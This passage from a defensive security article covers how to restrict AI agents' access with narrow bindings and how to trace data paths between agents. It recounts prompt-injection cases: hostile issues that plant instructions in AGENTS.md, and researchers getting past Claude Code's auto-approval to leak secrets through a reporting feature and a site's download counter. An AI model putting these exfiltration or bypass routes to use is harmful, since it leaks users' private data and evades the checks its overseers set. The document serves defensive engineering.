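| Hugging Face incident | – | – | failed | – | Probably |

For the agent that analyses a spreadsheet, a narrow binding would have a single method without arguments:

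```js
async read() {
  const upload = await this.env.UPLOADS.get(this.ctx.props.file);
  return await upload.text();
}
```

The host chooses the file, and the code can't request another. In BeyondTrust's demonstration, the hostile instructions were in the spreadsheet. If the attacker wrote the whole file, the sandbox would contain nothing the attacker didn't already know. But if the file is an export of 10,000 customer records and the attacker wrote only one, the other 9,999 could still leak through lookups. The binding can't block these lookups because they don't pass through it, so Amazon and Docker also had to block them separately.

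The credential flaw arose because the destination was a setting that a kit could change. If the company writes its own wrapper to send the agent's question to Anthropic, the server's address is a constant in the company's code, and an update to the kit can't change it. But many developers use third-party kits because they don't want to write such code. If the wrapper came with the kit, the same malicious update could replace it. To prevent that, the developer would have to pin the kit to one version and review each change before accepting it.

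For an approved host, the wrapper could offer one method that adds a comment to a particular issue, and keep the account and issue number in hidden properties. Hostile code then couldn't log in as somebody else or create a public repository. If the sandbox has access to private data, the code could still put that data in the comment. Preventing this requires controlling the flow of data.

The package proxy is the hardest case to judge. A narrow binding for it might look like this:

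```js
async getPackage(name, version) {
  if (!/^[a-z0-9-]+$/.test(name) || !/^\d+(\.\d+)*$/.test(version)) {
    throw new Error("Invalid package name or version");
  }
  const reply = await fetch(
    `https://packages.example.com/${name}/${version}`);
  return await reply.arrayBuffer();
}
```

The agent's code supplies two short pieces of text and can't address any other part of the proxy. The pattern for the version has to be this strict because one that accepted any mixture of digits and dots would accept "..", which means the folder above in a web address, and the request would go to a different part of the proxy.

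This would have kept the agents away from most of the service, though they could still have exploited any flaw in how the proxy handles ordinary package requests. Standard installation tools can't call `getPackage`, so to keep them working, the host would also have needed a web filter that checks the name and version in the same way.

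## What happens when several agents share a store or pass on their access?

A company can give every agent narrow bindings and still leak its salaries to the public, because agents can pass data through a store they share. Suppose agent A prepares the monthly payroll. It reads PAYROLL and writes a summary to NOTES, where the company's agents leave information for each other. Agent B answers questions from the public. It reads the questions and NOTES and writes to REPLIES, which go to whoever asked.

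Neither agent can leak the salaries alone, since A has no outside channel and B has no binding to PAYROLL. Both also satisfy Meta's Rule of Two, as long as nobody counts NOTES as private data. But together they form a path:

```text
PAYROLL → agent A → NOTES → agent B → REPLIES
```

If agent A mentions an employee's new salary in its summary, agent B may quote it in a reply, even without an attacker. A reviewer who checks one sandbox at a time will miss this because each sandbox contains only half of the data's path.

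Sharing also multiplies the possible flows. If each of ten agents reads its own private store and writes to its own destination, there are ten flows. If all ten can also read and write NOTES, data from any of the ten stores can reach any of the ten destinations, for 100 possible flows.

### Following the reads and writes

To find such paths, the company has to list what every agent reads and writes, then follow the data from store to store. A short program can do this:

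```python
grants = {
    "A": {"reads": {"PAYROLL"},            "writes": {"NOTES"}},
    "B": {"reads": {"QUESTIONS", "NOTES"}, "writes": {"REPLIES"}},
}

def reachable(store):
    found = {store}
    while True:
        new = {w for g in grants.values() if g["reads"] & found
                 for w in g["writes"]} - found
        if not new:
            return found
        found |= new
```

The program starts from PAYROLL and adds NOTES because A reads PAYROLL, then REPLIES because B reads NOTES. The company has to run the program again before each new grant. If a third agent later gets permission to copy NOTES into the public bug tracker, the salaries can reach the tracker too, even though nobody changed A or B.

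Some of the paths the test finds are harmless, because it assumes that an agent may copy anything it reads to anywhere it writes, and it ignores timing. If A's binding to NOTES accepts only "payroll finished" or "payroll delayed", the path still exists but can carry very little information. Labels like those in FIDES could also block the flow, as long as NOTES stores each entry's label with its text.

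A missing entry in the list is more serious than a false alarm. Agents may communicate through a message queue, a cache or a service that nobody thought of as a store. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in the Hugging Face incident had exchanged messages.

Listing every connection is easier when one configuration sets them all up. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes such a design for Agentic Workflows, which runs agents as automated jobs. The configuration determines which components run, which of them may communicate and what privileges they have. GitHub treats access tokens as capabilities and uses the configuration to control which component gets each one. A reviewer can trace the paths in one place, though a flaw in the firewall or the container software could still open a route that isn't in the configuration.

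### Text that the next run trusts

Instructions can travel along the same paths as data. Suppose the company lets both agents read and write NOTES. A stranger's question can now influence what B writes there, and A may treat B's note as a request from a colleague. A could then put salaries in NOTES, where B can read them. The company should therefore run the test from QUESTIONS as well as from PAYROLL. Any agent that reads a store on the list from QUESTIONS may be acting on a stranger's text.

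The two agents don't have to run at the same time. They can even be the same agent on different days, as with the note that carries a hostile ticket from Monday to Tuesday. Some products give such notes a privileged position. In Project Think, Pai and Reznykova describe a memory that the model can update itself and that is a section of the system prompt, the instructions at the start of every conversation. If the model saves a sentence from a hostile ticket as an important fact, later conversations will contain that sentence alongside the company's instructions.

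An agent in Project Think can also write extensions, small programs that give it new tools and remain available in later sessions. Each extension declares the permissions it needs. The example in the announcement can connect to GitHub and read and write the agent's files, so it adds a route from those files to GitHub that didn't exist when somebody reviewed the agent. Pai and Reznykova say that people can inspect and revoke extensions, but they don't describe anyone approving one before it loads.

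Coding agents have a similar weakness in their instruction files. Codex, for instance, takes guidance from a file called AGENTS.md in the project folder. NVIDIA showed that a malicious software library could plant instructions in this file. NVIDIA acknowledges that such an attacker is already running code on the machine, but the file also lets them influence the agent.

A folder can become unsafe after a user approves it. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, published by the security company Mindgard in February 2026, criticises the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI for continuing to trust a folder after its files change. All three vendors closed Mindgard's reports without treating the behaviour as a flaw. They would be right to worry about bringing back approval fatigue if the alternative were a prompt after every edit. But a product could ask again only when instructions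 or settings change, which happens much less often.

Copying text into a cache doesn't make it trustworthy. By default, Codex searches OpenAI's index of web pages instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to injected instructions but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

All of these places belong in the list of reads and writes, and each needs a binding of its own:

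| Store | What a later run may find there | A narrower binding |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | A stranger's text among the instructions | Separate memory for each customer, which runs that handle strangers' text can read but not change |
| Shared workspace | Changed instructions, settings or programs | A fresh copy for each run, with instruction files read-only |
| Cache | A hostile page, or another customer's result | Separate entries for each customer, marked as untrusted |
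| Reused sandbox | Files and bindings from an earlier task | A new sandbox for each task |

With separate memory, an agent that learns how to fix a common problem for one customer can't use that lesson for the next. The company could let a person move such lessons into a shared store that agents can read but not change.

### Novee's tests of three coding agents

In July 2026, the security company Novee published tests in which separate parts of a system trusted each other too readily. Its engineer Elad Meged examined Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the vendors' own public repositories. The agents ran in GitHub Actions, which starts automated jobs when, for example, somebody opens an issue. Anyone can open an issue, and nobody approves the agent's steps while the job runs. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged used the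 vendors' default configurations, so customers' mistakes don't explain the results.

OpenAI's workflow, which looked for duplicate issues, resembles agents A and B most closely. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on his talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes its two stages. In the first, Codex read the issue and classified it. An ordinary program then checked the classification, and in the second stage Codex applied the label, using a token that could change things on GitHub. The first stage had no token because it handled strangers' text, and the check in the middle was a sensible precaution. But both stages used the same workspace:

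```text
issue → stage 1 → classification → check → stage 2 (holds the token)
issue → stage 1 → shared workspace → stage 2 (holds the token)
```

The check covered only the first path. Even if the classification were correct, a hostile issue could get the first stage to leave instructions in AGENTS.md, and the second stage would load them as its own instructions.

OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the repository, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the protected files. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that OpenAI also documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. These changes fixed OpenAI's own workflow, but other organisations that run several stages in one workspace may still have the problem.

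In Anthropic's and Google's workflows, there was only one agent, and the trouble arose between it and the software around it. Anthropic's default configuration approved some commands in advance, since nobody was there to approve them during the job. As Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, recounts, Meged found three weaknesses in succession, each after Anthropic had repaired the one before:

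- Claude Code approved a command that looked harmless to 23 security checks but could start another program.
- It approved certain commands because they only read files, while a reporting feature published their output.
- It fetched pages from a list of approved sites without asking, and one of those sites publicly counted downloads, so the requests themselves could carry information out.

The second case shows most clearly how two reasonable decisions can combine to cause harm. Reading a file changes nothing, and reporting what the agent did helps the developer, but together they published secrets. The third shows that a list of reads and writes has to record everything a connection does. Fetching a page is a read, but it is also a write if the site publishes a visitor count.

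Anthropic paid Meged a bounty in each round, although it first replied that the unrestricted reading was outside its threat model. *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the last weakness as medium severity and lists it as affecting Claude Code until version 2.1.163. This rating seems fair for the approved site alone, but the potential harm depended on what else the agent could read, which a score for one flaw doesn't capture well.

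By default, Google let Gemini CLI run tools without asking in unattended jobs, limited by a list of permitted commands. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory, the software ignored the detailed entries in that list in this mode. It also trusted settings in the project folder, even when a stranger might have supplied them. Google had removed the secrets from the agent's environment, but the agent could still get them from the program that had started it.

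Google rated the problem 10.0, the highest possible severity. In April 2026, before Novee published its account, Gemini CLI began applying the list of commands and stopped loading a folder's settings unless the developer explicitly trusts the folder. For jobs that handle strangers' text, Google tells developers to harden the workflow first and then turn on the same trust setting, but the software still can't check whether the hardening was adequate.

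Meged argues that paying for each bypass separately encourages a vendor to consider the matter closed while the underlying weakness remains. Novee sells automated security testing, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the three successive findings in Anthropic's workflow support it. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations, though this is not evidence that anyone attacked them.

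### Checking again where the data arrives

Meged proposes that each component check again, at the point of use, whether it can trust something, instead of relying on a label that an earlier component attached. In OpenAI's workflow, the second stage would have to treat the whole workspace as untrusted, whatever the first stage reported.

OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* recommends running Codex last in a job, so that later steps don't inherit its changes. Its example reviews a proposed change in one job and posts the review from another. But the example gives permission to write to pull requests to the job that runs Codex, where only the posting job needs it. The posting job states no permissions, so it gets the repository's default ones. It would be safer to write:

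```yaml
jobs:
  codex:
    permissions:
      contents: read
  post_feedback:
    needs: codex
    permissions:
      pull-requests: write
```

The agent's job can then read the code but can't post, and a second job posts the review without running an agent. This protects the second job from changed files, but that job still publishes any secrets in the review because it posts whatever text Codex produced.

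### Passing a binding on

Agents can also share access directly. In a capability system, a program that holds a reference can usually give it to another program, which is called delegation. If agent A passes its PAYROLL binding to agent B, B can read the salaries and publish them without using NOTES.

Delegation can also make access narrower. Suppose the support agent wants another agent, HELPER, to summarise one ticket. Workers can pass functions to each other, so the support agent's code can wrap its own binding:

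```js
const tickets = this.env.TICKETS;
await this.env.HELPER.summarise(() => tickets.read("4711"));
```

HELPER receives a stub for a function that takes no arguments. When HELPER calls it, the support agent's sandbox reads ticket 4711 and returns the text. HELPER can't ask for another ticket, so it has less access than the agent that called it. A wrapper can never give HELPER more access than the support agent has. If the host withdraws TICKETS, the function stops working too.

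Giving each subagent only the access it needs is much better than giving every subagent full access. Pluto Security's *Securing OpenAI Codex* notes that the subagents in a Codex session inherit its sandbox and approval policy and don't form a separate security boundary. Splitting a task among them may save time, but a hostile document that reaches one of them can still lead it to misuse any of the session's access.

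Even so, a host may want to forbid both kinds of delegation, for three reasons. The model writes the code that decides what to pass on, so hostile text can influence the choice. HELPER may also have bindings that the support agent lacks. If it can write to the public bug tracker, for example, it could publish any ticket it can read, so sharing even one is a risk. Finally, delegation makes the host's records misleading. Cloudflare lets the host log every call to a binding, but HELPER's reads would arrive through the support agent's stub and appear under the support agent's name.

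Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a description of a real case in which developers had authorised Cline, a coding assistant, to act for them. After an attacker compromised Cline, it passed that authority to a separate agent that the developers had never evaluated or agreed to use.

Refusing to transfer the TICKETS stub wouldn't prevent delegation, because the support agent could pass a wrapper around it or copy the ticket's text. But as Miller, Yee and Shapiro argued, a program can only pass a capability to a program it can already reach, so the host can leave out the HELPER binding or replace it with a class of its own that accepts only a ticket number. In the second case, the host checks the number, runs the path test with the proposed grant included, and gives HELPER its own binding to that ticket. This takes more work than letting agents arrange access themselves, but it lets the host track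 which agents have access to what.

### Child agents with separate databases

Project Think separates agents more firmly than Codex does. A parent agent can start child agents, and each child has its own database, conversation, memory and tools. Cloudflare's runtime prevents the children from sharing data unless code passes it between them. If agents A and B were two such children, they would not share a NOTES store.

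They would still have a common parent. The parent calls a method on each child and receives the result. It doesn't need to open the payroll child's database to learn a salary if the child includes one in its answer:

```text
PAYROLL → child A → parent → child B → REPLIES
```

In Pai and Reznykova's example, a parent sends the same task to two child agents at once, one for research and one for review, then combines their answers. Neither child receives the other's answer, so hostile text that one reads can't influence the other during that task. But the combined answer can contain everything either child returned, and the parent may use it in the next task it hands out.

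A parent that is a language model can therefore pass salaries from one child to another, just as a single conversation connected the BILLING and ISSUES sandboxes. Ordinary code in the parent can prevent this by accepting only fixed answers from the payroll child, such as "finished" or "delayed".

A child may also have a way to send data out that doesn't appear among its bindings. In another of Pai and Reznykova's examples, the parent gives the child a function that receives the answer piece by piece as the child writes it. Passing on this function delegates a binding, so the company has to list it with the others. If the function forwards the text straight to a public chat, the child can publish salaries before any code in the parent has checked the finished answer.
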